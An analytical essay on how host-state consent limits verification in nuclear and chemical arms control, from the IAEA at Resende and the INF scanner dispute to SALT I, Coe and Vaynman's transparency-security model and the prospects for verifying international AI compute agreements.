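# Host Consent in the Verification of Arms Control and AI Agreements

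## What host consent is and when it is given

Host consent is the permission a state gives for outsiders to check what goes on in its territory. The question arises whenever governments agree to limit something dangerous and want to know whether the others are complying. Verification means collecting evidence and judging from it whether a party complies, while monitoring means only collecting the evidence. The host state is the state where the thing to be checked is located, or which has jurisdiction over it. The inspecting party is the foreign government or international body that does the checking. Most of the experience comes from nuclear and chemical arms control. No treaty yet provides for inspections of artificial intelligence, but people drafting proposals for one keep finding that nearly every good method of checking requires the host to let someone or something in.

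A dispute in Brazil shows what that means in practice. In early 2004, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, came to a uranium enrichment plant that Brazil was building at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Enrichment plants can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Brazil belonged to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so it owed the inspectors access. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*, Brazilian officials kept them to the vicinity of the plant, where they could watch uranium arrive and leave, and barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components. Morrison, in *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*, describes panels that hid the centrifuges' rotors and casings. *Brazil’s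 Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in the journal *Science*, says Brazil refused to let inspectors into the plant at all. These accounts don't quite fit together, since inspectors who saw the panels were presumably inside the plant, but they may describe different visits. In all three, Brazil refused some access to inspectors who had a treaty right to it.

It is not clear whether Brazil breached its 1991 safeguards agreement. Morrison reads article 2 as allowing the IAEA to do what was necessary to verify the programme, but article 4 also required the agency to preserve technological secrets, and Brazil relied on that. By late November 2004 the two sides had reached a settlement, whose terms remain confidential. Brazil reportedly shrank the panels and accepted more checks at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the machines, and the IAEA dropped its request for total and unrestricted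 access.

A legal right of access is the host's promise to let inspectors in, and it determines who is at fault if they are kept out. Physical access still depends on guards, visa officers, escorts and plant managers, all of whom work for the host or live under its law. The right is still worth having. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that a state's reluctance to cooperate gives timely warning of possible cheating and allows others to respond. But a refusal is ambiguous evidence. At Resende, for example, the inspectors reportedly came away satisfied.

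### Why the law starts from consent

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates duties only for the states that join it. Officials of one state may not exercise their powers in another state's territory without its consent. An international inspectorate has only the authority its members gave it, which is why ElBaradei wrote that no verification system can be stricter than the legal instrument behind it.

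The Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on the inspection protocol of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, considers a military base that a member state runs on the territory of a state that never joined. If inspectors want to visit the base, the member must do everything it can to get them in, but the territorial state is not bound by the treaty and can refuse. The member must then show that it tried, and it must still demonstrate its compliance by some other means. The negotiators had bases and other government-owned facilities in mind and left out property that private companies hold abroad. That omission would matter a good deal for AI, because private companies own most of the data centres.

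The one exception to the rule of consent is that the UN Security Council can adopt decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter that bind every UN member, including a host that objects. Even these decisions rest on a weak and general form of consent, since states accepted the Council's powers when they joined the UN. They are also of little use against the five permanent members, which include the leading AI powers, the United States and China, because each can veto a decision. And under a binding decision, as under a treaty right, inspectors still need someone at the site to let them in.

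### Six points at which a host decides

A host consents at least six times: when it joins the agreement, declares its sites, accepts the inspectors, allows a visit, permits what the inspectors do there, and stays in the agreement.

A state can take decades to join a treaty. Brazil did not join the NPT until 1998. According to Morrison, its foreign minister, Francisco Rezek, said in 1990 that the country had no plans for a bomb but did not want foreign controls that might hinder its nuclear objectives. A state can also accept verification in stages. Brazil had still not signed the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, when the Resende plant opened in May 2006.

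Next the host declares what it has and where. The places it lists are called declared sites, and a routine inspection is a visit to one of them under standing rules, not prompted by an accusation. Writing in UNIDIR's journal, Rich Hooper, who had managed the IAEA's programme to strengthen safeguards, compared the traditional system to a financial audit. Plant operators keep accounts of nuclear material, the state forwards them, and inspectors check them against the material. The audit can show that the state's report is correct, but not that it is complete. Iraq, a member of the NPT, left a weapons programme out of its declarations, and inspectors uncovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991.

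The host also has a say over who inspects it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspectorate sends every member the names, nationalities and ranks of proposed inspectors, and each member answers within 30 days. The test-ban protocol has a similar rule, and the Federation of American Scientists commentary shows how carefully the drafters worked to stop a host from using its veto over names to block inspections. Silence counts as acceptance. A state may reject a name without giving a reason, and may change its mind later, but it cannot remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of that team's inspection. It must accept enough people to make inspections workable, and it must issue visas within 48 hours. These rules don't help if the host withdraws an inspector's accreditation on the spot. Iran did this in 2019 after an alarm, reported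 by SpaceWar, at the gate of its Natanz plant. According to Crisis Group, the IAEA disputed Iran's account of events.

When inspectors arrive, the host may have no choice on paper about admitting them. Under paragraph 35 of the chemical convention's annex, which Acts Online reproduces, a host that has received notice of a team "shall ensure its immediate entry into the territory". But entry into the territory does not mean access to every room. When American and IAEA teams worked at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, they could visit only three of its many buildings, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The article concludes more generally that inspectors will find what the host is willing to show them or unable to hide.

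Inspectors who have been admitted to a site still need permission to use their instruments. The best example comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles. American inspectors lived at the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and watched its exit. The plant had once produced the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still produced the SS-25, which it allowed. The two look much alike from outside, according to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, so the Americans had a right to X-ray the railcars that carried missiles out. Their X-ray machine, CargoScan, was installed and working by January 1990, but Soviet officials then raised objections about data storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. According to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists,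 a railcar came out on 1 March and the Soviets would not move it to the scanner. It sat in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, while the two governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets took it away, and two more missile cars left the same day, all without a scan.

The inspectors measured the cars by hand and looked into an opened canister, but the one instrument that Washington considered critical went unused until the host agreed to it. The treaty right mattered here mainly as the basis for a complaint by Secretary of State James Baker, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint the treaty had ever produced. Experts from both sides spent five days at the plant, settled the technical objections, and had the scanner running by the end of March.

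Samples raise the same problem. OpenJurist's *22 USC 6724* forbids sending any sample from a chemical inspection in the United States to a laboratory outside the country. Interviews also depend on the host, but it is harder to write rules for them because the person interviewed stays behind when the inspectors leave.

Last, the host has to stay in the agreement. A member of the NPT can leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

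### Methods in order of the permission they need

Some kinds of checking are still possible if a host refuses at one of these points. The table lists the main methods by how much the host has to allow, from least to most.

| Method | What the host must allow | What a refusal leaves |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means: satellites, seismic stations and other sensors a state runs itself | Nothing, though a promise not to interfere helps | The method still works, unless the host hides things |
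| Data declarations | An account of what it holds and where | Outside estimates, with no official figure to test |
| Remote sensors, such as cameras inside a plant | Installation, power and an unbroken flow of data | A gap in the record |
| Routine inspection | Entry to declared sites under standing rules | Declarations that nobody has checked on the spot |
| Challenge inspection | Entry on suspicion, possibly to a place it never declared | A suspicion, plus the fact of the refusal |
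| Permanent presence | Foreign inspectors who live at the site | Visits, with unwatched time between them |

The distinction between the lower rows is not sharp. The Foreign Service Journal lists "cooperative measures", in which the host makes itself easier for the other side's satellites to observe, and any monitoring that needs this kind of help is cooperative monitoring. Some sensors, such as cameras, work at a distance only after someone has allowed them on site. *Verification and implementation*, a unit of an online course on arms control, notes that the IAEA uses cameras at nuclear facilities around the world.

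More permission does not always give the inspecting state more knowledge. An inspection covers one place at one time. A challenge inspection, which a state demands because it suspects a violation, can reach places that routine visits cannot, but the right to demand one is limited. Under the test-ban treaty, the requesting state would have to present evidence and win the support of 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council, and it could be charged for the preparations if the request failed. The inspection could then cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and last 60 days, or 130 with an extension. Permanent presence requires the most permission on the list, but it gives complete coverage of only one gate, and the host still controls where the inspectors go. The 30 Americans at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres. Their nurse, Phyllis Sanders, recalled in a letter reprinted in the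 Federation of American Scientists history that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, that the answer was often no, and that an escort always went with them.

### What there is to count in AI

Proposals for AI agreements mostly aim to control how powerful a system anyone may build, or who may build it. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, a developer passes enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the numbers until its outputs improve. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Both training and inference use AI chips, which perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply the power and cooling they need.

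Compute is the processing power that training or running a model uses. One can count it in chips, or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The two counts are connected:

total operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of that year's most powerful models at about 10²⁵ operations. Developers have since gone well past that. A site with 10,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. With half as many chips, it would need 58 days. An inspector who counts chips can therefore work out how fast a site could train a model, but needs some record of the chips' use to learn whether anyone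 did.

Compute is the usual thing to count because the other ingredients, training data and program code, are hard to find: they fit on a drive and anyone can copy them. Chips are physical objects, only a few factories can make the advanced ones, and in large numbers they draw a lot of power and give off heat. But compute is an imperfect measure because the same chips can train a model or run one. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors will probably need chips with built-in activity logs to detect a forbidden training run inside a known data centre.

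"Verification methods for international AI agreements" sorts ten methods into three categories, on much the same principle as the table above. "National technical means" need little or no access, and include remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Access-dependent methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and need the approval of the suspected state. Hardware-dependent methods need an agreement on how manufacturers build chips, so that a chip reports its location or signals when somebody uses it in a forbidden way.

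The first category is broader than the arms control term it is named after, and I think a host may be able to stop some of what it includes.

A whistleblower in the host country is subject to the host's police. Putting a meter on the host's power grid requires either permission or espionage, as Wasil and colleagues acknowledge when they mention that spies might obtain grid data.

Hardware-dependent methods have no close counterpart in the table, because the decision is made earlier and elsewhere. The states that make advanced chips agree on the design, and a state that later imports the chips accepts the reporting mechanism with them, without ever having to admit a visitor. Its cooperation still matters, since its engineers could alter a chip's low-level software or fake its location, and the many chips already in circulation have no such mechanism.

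## Why a state refuses inspections that would clear it

A state that is keeping its promises may still refuse inspectors because it has something else to protect. Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after suspending its weapons programmes because its leaders thought the United States would use the inspections to overthrow them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, and later writers, including some who work on AI, have built on it.

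In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of its total output, on armed forces. Rivals arm to improve their bargaining position in disputes, and in principle they could negotiate the same settlement without buying the weapons. The obvious explanation for why they rarely do is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a suspected state could remove that fear by admitting enough inspectors to enough places that any cheating would be discovered at once. The puzzle is why states don't allow this.

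Coe and Vaynman argue that a state may refuse inspections that would clear it because an inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. The access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that the other side could use, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

### The model

In the model, state B might arm and state A might respond. (In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman let both states arm and get much the same results.) In each round A either acts against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. The action could be an invasion, a limited strike, support for a coup, sanctions, or A's own arms build-up. The model treats all of these as costly conflict, because each is expensive and protects A's power relative to B's.

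If A makes an offer, B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. A rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it chooses whether to try to arm. An attempt uses resources and may fail. If it succeeds, everybody knows at once, since B has every reason to reveal its new strength. If it fails, A may or may not notice before the next round, but A never detects an attempt that B didn't make.

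The table defines the symbols in words. The last column gives invented values for an example further on.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff in the next round is worth now, as a share of the same payoff today | 0.9 |
| k | What one attempt to arm costs B | 0.1 |
| λ | The chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.3 |
| τ(closed) | The chance that A detects a failed attempt without B's help | 0.1 |
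| τ(open) | The same chance once B has opened up | varies |
| W(A, closed), W(B, closed) | What conflict is worth to each state while B is closed | 5 and 3 |
| W(A, open), W(B, open) | What conflict is worth to each state while B is open | varies |
| W(B, armed) | What conflict is worth to B once it has armed | 8 |

The disputed prize is worth 1 per round, so over all future rounds it is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 in the example. Conflict destroys part of that value. Opening up either helps A and hurts B in a conflict, or makes no difference.

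Without an agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or fights. As the appendix explains, B stays closed only to keep A from learning things that would help A in a conflict. B isn't hiding its intentions, because A already knows that B is arming.

Under an agreement, B promises not to arm and A offers B more in return. Sometimes A's own spies and satellites are good enough to check the promise, and B can stay closed. If they aren't, B has to open up, and then the agreement must meet two conditions. One is about deterrence:

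δ × [λ + τ(open) × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × [W(B, armed) − P(B)] − k

P(B) is what B has left if A catches and punishes it. S is the surplus, what remains of the total after each side sets aside what it would get if the agreement collapsed. The most A can offer B as a reward for compliance is S. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that B would lose it by cheating, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone sees the result, or because it fails and A detects it. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. Better detection raises the left side.

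The other condition is about security:

1 + δ × W(A, open) + δ × [λ × W(B, armed) + (1 − λ) × V(B)] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

V(B) is what B gets if there is no agreement. Each state might also gain by leaving an agreement it has made. A can use what its inspectors have learned to attack, or to build exactly the weapons that B can't counter. B can send the inspectors home and then start to arm, which warns A immediately but stops A from striking while B is exposed. The agreement has to give each state at least as much as it would get by leaving. The more B opens up, the more A would get by leaving, and at some point the total of 10 is too small to satisfy both.

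Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, the two states could always reach an agreement, however much B was tempted to cheat. Suppose B could arm very quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would know as soon as B began arming and would respond as slowly as it would have without an agreement. A would be no worse off militarily, and until then both states would save the cost of arming. The result assumes that rounds are short and that B is unlikely to finish arming in any one of them.

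### A worked example

The numbers in the table are hypothetical. The 0.3 chance of success is higher than Coe and Vaynman have in mind, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

Without an agreement, these two states fight. If A let B arm in peace, B could expect about 5.57, and B's attempts to arm would reduce the total from 10 to about 9.73. That would leave A with about 4.16, less than the 5 it gets from conflict. So A chooses conflict, B gets 3, and the fighting destroys the remaining 2, which is the surplus an agreement could save.

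A's own intelligence isn't good enough to deter B from cheating. With detection at 0.1, the left side of the deterrence condition is 0.9 × 0.37 × 2, or about 0.67, while the right side is 0.27 × 5 − 0.1, or 1.25. An agreement therefore requires B to allow inspections.

Now suppose that opening up transfers value in conflict from B to A, in proportion to the detection it adds. The results depend on how much value leaks in this way:

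| Value B loses to A per unit of added detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | no limit | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | no limit | yes |
| 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.69 | only just |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.41 | no |

The security condition requires that conflict be worth no more than about 5.61 to A while B is open. With a leak of 0.4, conflict would be worth only 5.36 to A even if A were certain to detect every attempt, so the condition always holds and any detection level from about 0.61 upward supports an agreement. With a leak of 2, A reaches the limit at a detection level of only 0.41. The larger leak also makes deterrence harder, because an exposed B does worse in a conflict and so has more to gain from arming. Deterring B then takes a detection level of about 0.91, so no level of openness meets both conditions. B has to refuse inspections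 even though it would rather keep its promise than cheat at that level of detection.

How much secret information an inspection exposes depends on the weapon and the country. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on assembling it into bombs. A few large plants make the material, slowly and in ways that are hard to disguise. Assembly is quick and small-scale, could happen at many military bases, and looks like ordinary work with explosives, so inspectors would have to visit the places where a state keeps its other secrets. Inspectors have less left to discover in a country where civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on the economy and the armed forces. The same visit is much more dangerous to a host whose army runs the sites and whose government conceals most of its affairs.

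### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

The arms talks of the 1920s and 1930s are a good test of the theory, because the same governments discussed several kinds of weapon and agreed to limit only one. The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Neither treaty provided for inspectors. Years of talks on land and air forces produced no agreement.

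Warships were easy to watch from outside because they were enormous and shipyards usually built them in the open. Construction also took years, which left other states time to respond. The British Admiralty concluded in 1932 that no one needed inspections to verify the number of ships or the size of their guns, because there could be no real doubt about either. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but would notice a large one. American and French officials took a similar view.

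Armies and air forces were harder to limit because a country with conscription could call up trained men from civilian life, and a factory that made passenger aircraft could soon make bombers. British officials complained that little separated commercial from military aviation, and the Americans ruled out direct limits on military aircraft for the same reason. Coe and Vaynman point out in a footnote that spies could have checked a ban on all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, without inspectors, but that such a ban would have deprived the civilian economy of their use.

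After the First World War, the Allies supervised Germany's disarmament on the spot, and both the British and the French thought this had worked. France wanted inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused because, according to its internal papers, it feared revealing its military weakness. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke in 1933 of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised under the Locarno Treaty to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would show the French that the promise was worthless. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn about American defences in the Philippines.

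These documents are strong evidence that Britain refused inspections because of what inspectors would learn, but they fit the model less neatly than Coe and Vaynman suggest. In the model, the inspecting state exploits what it learns. Britain was partly worried that an ally with no wish to attack it might stop relying on it. A two-state model leaves out this harm, so a host with allies may have even more reason to refuse than the two conditions imply.

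Coe and Vaynman also considered whether the governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. They found little sign of this in the British and American papers. The question came up at the conferences, but each country tended to argue that the weapons it relied on were defensive.

### Technology that hides in civilian use

The interwar officials' statements about ships and aircraft suggest that much depends on the technology itself. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) divide the problem into two dimensions, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how a country develops and deploys it, and how fast one use can turn into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A technology that is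 cheap and found everywhere is located near many other secrets.

In terms of the example above, poor distinguishability means that A needs more of B's help to reach a given level of detection, and deep integration makes the leak larger. Vaynman and Volpe looked at 24 weapon technologies in 29 episodes, which fall into four groups:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, such as warships. Agreements rely on intelligence or on restricted inspections |
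| Hard to tell apart | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology. Agreements are narrow and often need intrusive inspections | 5 episodes, such as drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

The only agreement found in the bottom right corner, the "dead zone", is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Space technology is the paper's most persuasive case, because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. Early satellites did little, and American analysts could tell what each one was for. In 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which has no provisions for verification. By the late 1970s, armed forces and companies depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, Soviet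 negotiators kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that only inspections could settle such questions, and that what inspectors might learn could be an unacceptable risk. Relations also worsened over these years, which makes the technology's effect harder to isolate. But the first talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same governments had signed an agreement on missiles that June.

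Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone as well. The difference between a military and a civilian system may lie deep in the code, and states won't want to show each other code that many of their other systems share. They suggest that governments try to limit how states use AI, which outsiders can observe more easily, though only after the damage is done. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, is more hopeful and argues that an agreement can succeed without an ideal balance between transparency and security.

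The pessimistic forecast is about algorithms, whereas most current proposals would count chips and computing power. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places a large training cluster somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. Its size and power use make it fairly easy to find, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who examined its workload could learn how fast the host can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The host therefore has more to fear from that examination than from the cluster being found.

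### Domestic politics and the choice of cases

Many scholars before Coe and Vaynman thought that domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control. Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, still objects that technical accounts give too little weight to political factors, such as relations between the leading countries. In the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, for example, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could live with, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

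Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. Hawks demand more inspection than the other side can safely allow. If inspections revealed nothing that endangered the inspected state, both governments could accept whatever level their most sceptical citizens wanted, and the domestic dispute would end. In the appendix, they add that hawks and doves in Washington mostly disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much cheating would matter.

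That reply works for people who sincerely worry about cheating, but not for people who oppose an agreement for other reasons and use verification as an excuse, since no number of inspectors would satisfy them. Coe and Vaynman's own account of the INF Treaty is also evidence against it. They report that Soviet leaders came to accept inspections largely because they decided that their generals were hiding incompetence, and that exposing it would do little harm to Soviet power. The leaders had changed their minds about whose secrets deserved protection, which is a matter of domestic politics.

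Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. In *Enemies in Agreement*, which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, she argues that political upheaval in one country can make an agreement more likely. A government that is sure its rival would cheat sees no point in negotiating. If turmoil or new leaders make it less sure, it may risk an agreement, provided that the monitoring is intrusive enough to protect it. She still counts the trade-off among the drawbacks of monitoring, but in her account domestic politics helps determine when states will accept it. This seems more convincing than the claim that politics matters only because of the trade-off.

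A more basic objection is that the states must first want an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks that today's leaders don't, because they see little danger in going without one and fear that seeming eager would weaken them in other disputes. The worked example can illustrate this if we suppose that conflict is worth 6 to A, so that fighting destroys only 1 of the total. Certain detection then fails to deter B, even if the inspectors learn nothing else (the left side of the condition is 0.9 and the right side is 1.25). Coe and Vaynman avoid this outcome by assuming that B can't arm much in a single round. Where a state could arm very quickly and neither side much fears going without an agreement, an agreement may fail for reasons unrelated to inspectors.

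Coe and Vaynman may also have chosen cases that suit their argument. They say they chose Iraq, the interwar talks and the Cold War because the periods, weapons and governments were so different, and that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. That share shows that the cases matter, but not that they are typical, and Coe and Vaynman examined only some of the Cold War negotiations. The cases include successes as well as failures, which makes biased selection less of a concern.

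Vaynman and Volpe meet this objection more directly by covering every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They left out components such as microprocessors. No international agreement limits these, so including them would have made the theory look better than it deserves. The main weakness is that they had to use their own judgment to classify each technology. They count military aircraft as easy to tell from civilian ones in agreements from the Korean Armistice of 1953 onward, whereas British and American officials between the world wars thought the two were hard to tell apart. Aircraft may have changed in the meantime, but another researcher could have classified them differently. Vaynman is also an author of both articles, so the second is not a fully independent test of the first.

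### Would a neutral inspectorate remove the problem?

If the danger is that A will misuse what it learns, B could admit a third party instead, a remedy Coe and Vaynman discuss. The third party would get full access and tell A only whether B was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, because A can verify compliance without learning B's secrets.

In practice, both states have to trust the inspectorate. A must believe that it will report any cheating it finds, and B that it will keep everything else confidential and that none of its staff spy for A. The CIA reportedly penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq, so the worry about spies is realistic. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. West Germany still went on to accept inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to the nature of the sites, because inspecting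 a civilian nuclear plant reveals little about a country's other forces. West Germany also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union check that it wasn't building a bomb.

However, a neutral inspectorate doesn't have to stop every leak. In the worked example, an agreement becomes possible once the leak falls from 2 to about 1.03, so an inspectorate that halved the leak would be enough. It would also have to report reliably, since every violation it missed or kept quiet about would lower A's chance of detection. An international body can therefore make possible some agreements that two rivals could never reach alone, but how many depends on how much there is to steal at the sites and how well the body keeps secrets.

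Daley thinks AI inspections need more than trust in the inspector. He wants monitoring systems that separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that let the host check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Nobody yet knows whether anyone can build such systems for large AI clusters and secure them against a major power's intelligence service. He also points out that better analysis makes the same data more revealing. A series of simple reports on chip use, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might show when a laboratory runs its experiments. The inspecting state can store those reports and study them again with better tools in ten years, so a host deciding how much to allow has to consider what they might reveal then as well as now.

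## What can be checked without entering the country

A state can avoid the trade-off between transparency and security if others can check its behaviour from outside. Between the world wars, observers could watch warships being built in open shipyards. Since the 1960s, outside checks have relied mostly on satellites.

Satellites photograph the same place repeatedly, and analysts compare the pictures for cleared ground, new roads or half-built silos, then count what they find. This works for things that are large enough to see, stay in place, take longer to build than the gap between two pictures, and look different from anything harmless. A concrete silo for an intercontinental missile fits this description well, but a missile on a truck doesn't. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said in 1987 that crews could move mobile launchers often and at night, and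 could hide them far more easily than silos. Coe and Vaynman quote him to explain why the INF Treaty needed inspectors when earlier missile agreements had not.

### From the freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at current numbers, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. In private, American officials didn't want them either. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, they feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped those warheads get past defences. But the officials also thought they couldn't tell whether the Soviets were complying without inspections.

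The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I (from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) in 1972 without providing for inspectors. Washington had dropped its earlier demand for inspections because officials now thought satellites were good enough. Satellite photographs showed launchers reliably but hardly showed missiles at all, so SALT I froze silos and submarine launch tubes instead of the missiles that an American proposal in 1964 would have frozen. Either country could therefore store spare missiles or put more warheads on each missile without breaking the agreement, and both went on to add warheads.

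Coe and Vaynman conclude that better satellites made the difference between the 1964 freeze proposal and SALT I in 1972. (The appendix misdates SALT I to 1979, the year of its successor, which makes the interval look nearly twice as long as it was.) Satellites probably do explain why SALT I could do without inspectors, but the Soviet Union also had more reason to want an agreement by 1972, and the agreement was narrower. The United States had recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite in 1960, so by 1964 it had the basic technology but lacked coverage and detail. The Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964, and a freeze would have locked in that disadvantage, as the appendix acknowledges. By 1972 it had caught up in long-range missiles. SALT I also left out bombers and medium-range missiles, which the 1964 proposal had covered.

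### What the host still has to permit

Even SALT I relied on some consent. In article V of the 1972 agreement on launchers, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, for example by jamming or blinding a satellite, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment, such as roofing over silos. Article XII of the companion treaty on missile defences had the same clauses. These promises were a concession from Moscow, which in 1955 had rejected President Eisenhower's plan for each side to fly over the other's territory, calling it a cover for spying.

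The clauses also made a state's refusal to be observed grounds for complaint. A roof over a silo is ambiguous if no rule forbids it. Once a state has promised not to conceal anything, other parties can object to the roof itself, whether or not there is anything illegal underneath.

The promise did not require either side to change its existing practices for building, assembling or overhauling weapons, so a state could keep doing under cover whatever it already did there. The two sides could also disagree about why something was covered. In the 1970s American crews put shelters over Minuteman missile silos to keep the weather off during construction. The Soviet Union objected that the shelters hid the silos from its satellites, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

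Wasil and colleagues suggest similar commitments for AI, modelled on the later START treaties. These commitments would protect satellites from interference and add an exchange of data. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation measures such sites for a public database. One of these buildings can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips. SALT I's exemption for existing practices would let Amazon keep building them unless the agreement dropped the exemption and regulated how a private company designs its cooling.

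### Three inspections or seven

Satellites were little help in detecting underground nuclear tests, and in the early 1960s seismologists abroad couldn't always tell an explosion from an earthquake. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors had to visit the site. The Soviet Union argued that inspections should be voluntary because compulsory ones would gather information unrelated to testing, which it called espionage. A secret American paper from 1963, cited by Coe and Vaynman, said Moscow mainly feared that access would help the United States pick targets, and also disliked having an authority on Soviet soil that it didn't control.

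This was the background to Khrushchev's offer of three inspections a year and Washington's demand for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, but the number of inspections illustrates the problem most clearly. Suppose, for illustration, that seismologists record 50 unexplained tremors in a year and that five are secret tests. If inspectors choose tremors at random and each visit settles what happened there, the chance of catching at least one test is about 28 percent with three visits and about 55 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by starting with the most suspicious tremors.

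More inspections clearly help, but the arithmetic doesn't show how many are enough. A 28 percent risk might deter a government that would lose a great deal if caught, but a senator who wants certainty will not accept 55 percent. How much of the remaining risk to accept is a political choice, an argument Daley takes from Gallagher's history of nuclear verification.

People can also use real doubts about verification for their own ends. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practicality depended on the geology, the construction of the cavity and other traces the work might leave. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed conditions that favoured cheating and said any remaining chance of evasion was reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being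 caught. The scientific evidence limited what either side could credibly claim, but it did not settle the dispute.

The 1963 test ban treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other states could monitor without inspections. As in SALT I, the negotiators limited the agreement to what outsiders could observe.

### Data centres from above

A large AI data centre is more like a missile silo than a mobile missile because it stays in one place, covers a large area and takes time to build. Among the sites covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, ranged from one year to 3.6 years. AI in small mobile devices is different, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles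 to detailed rules for such devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

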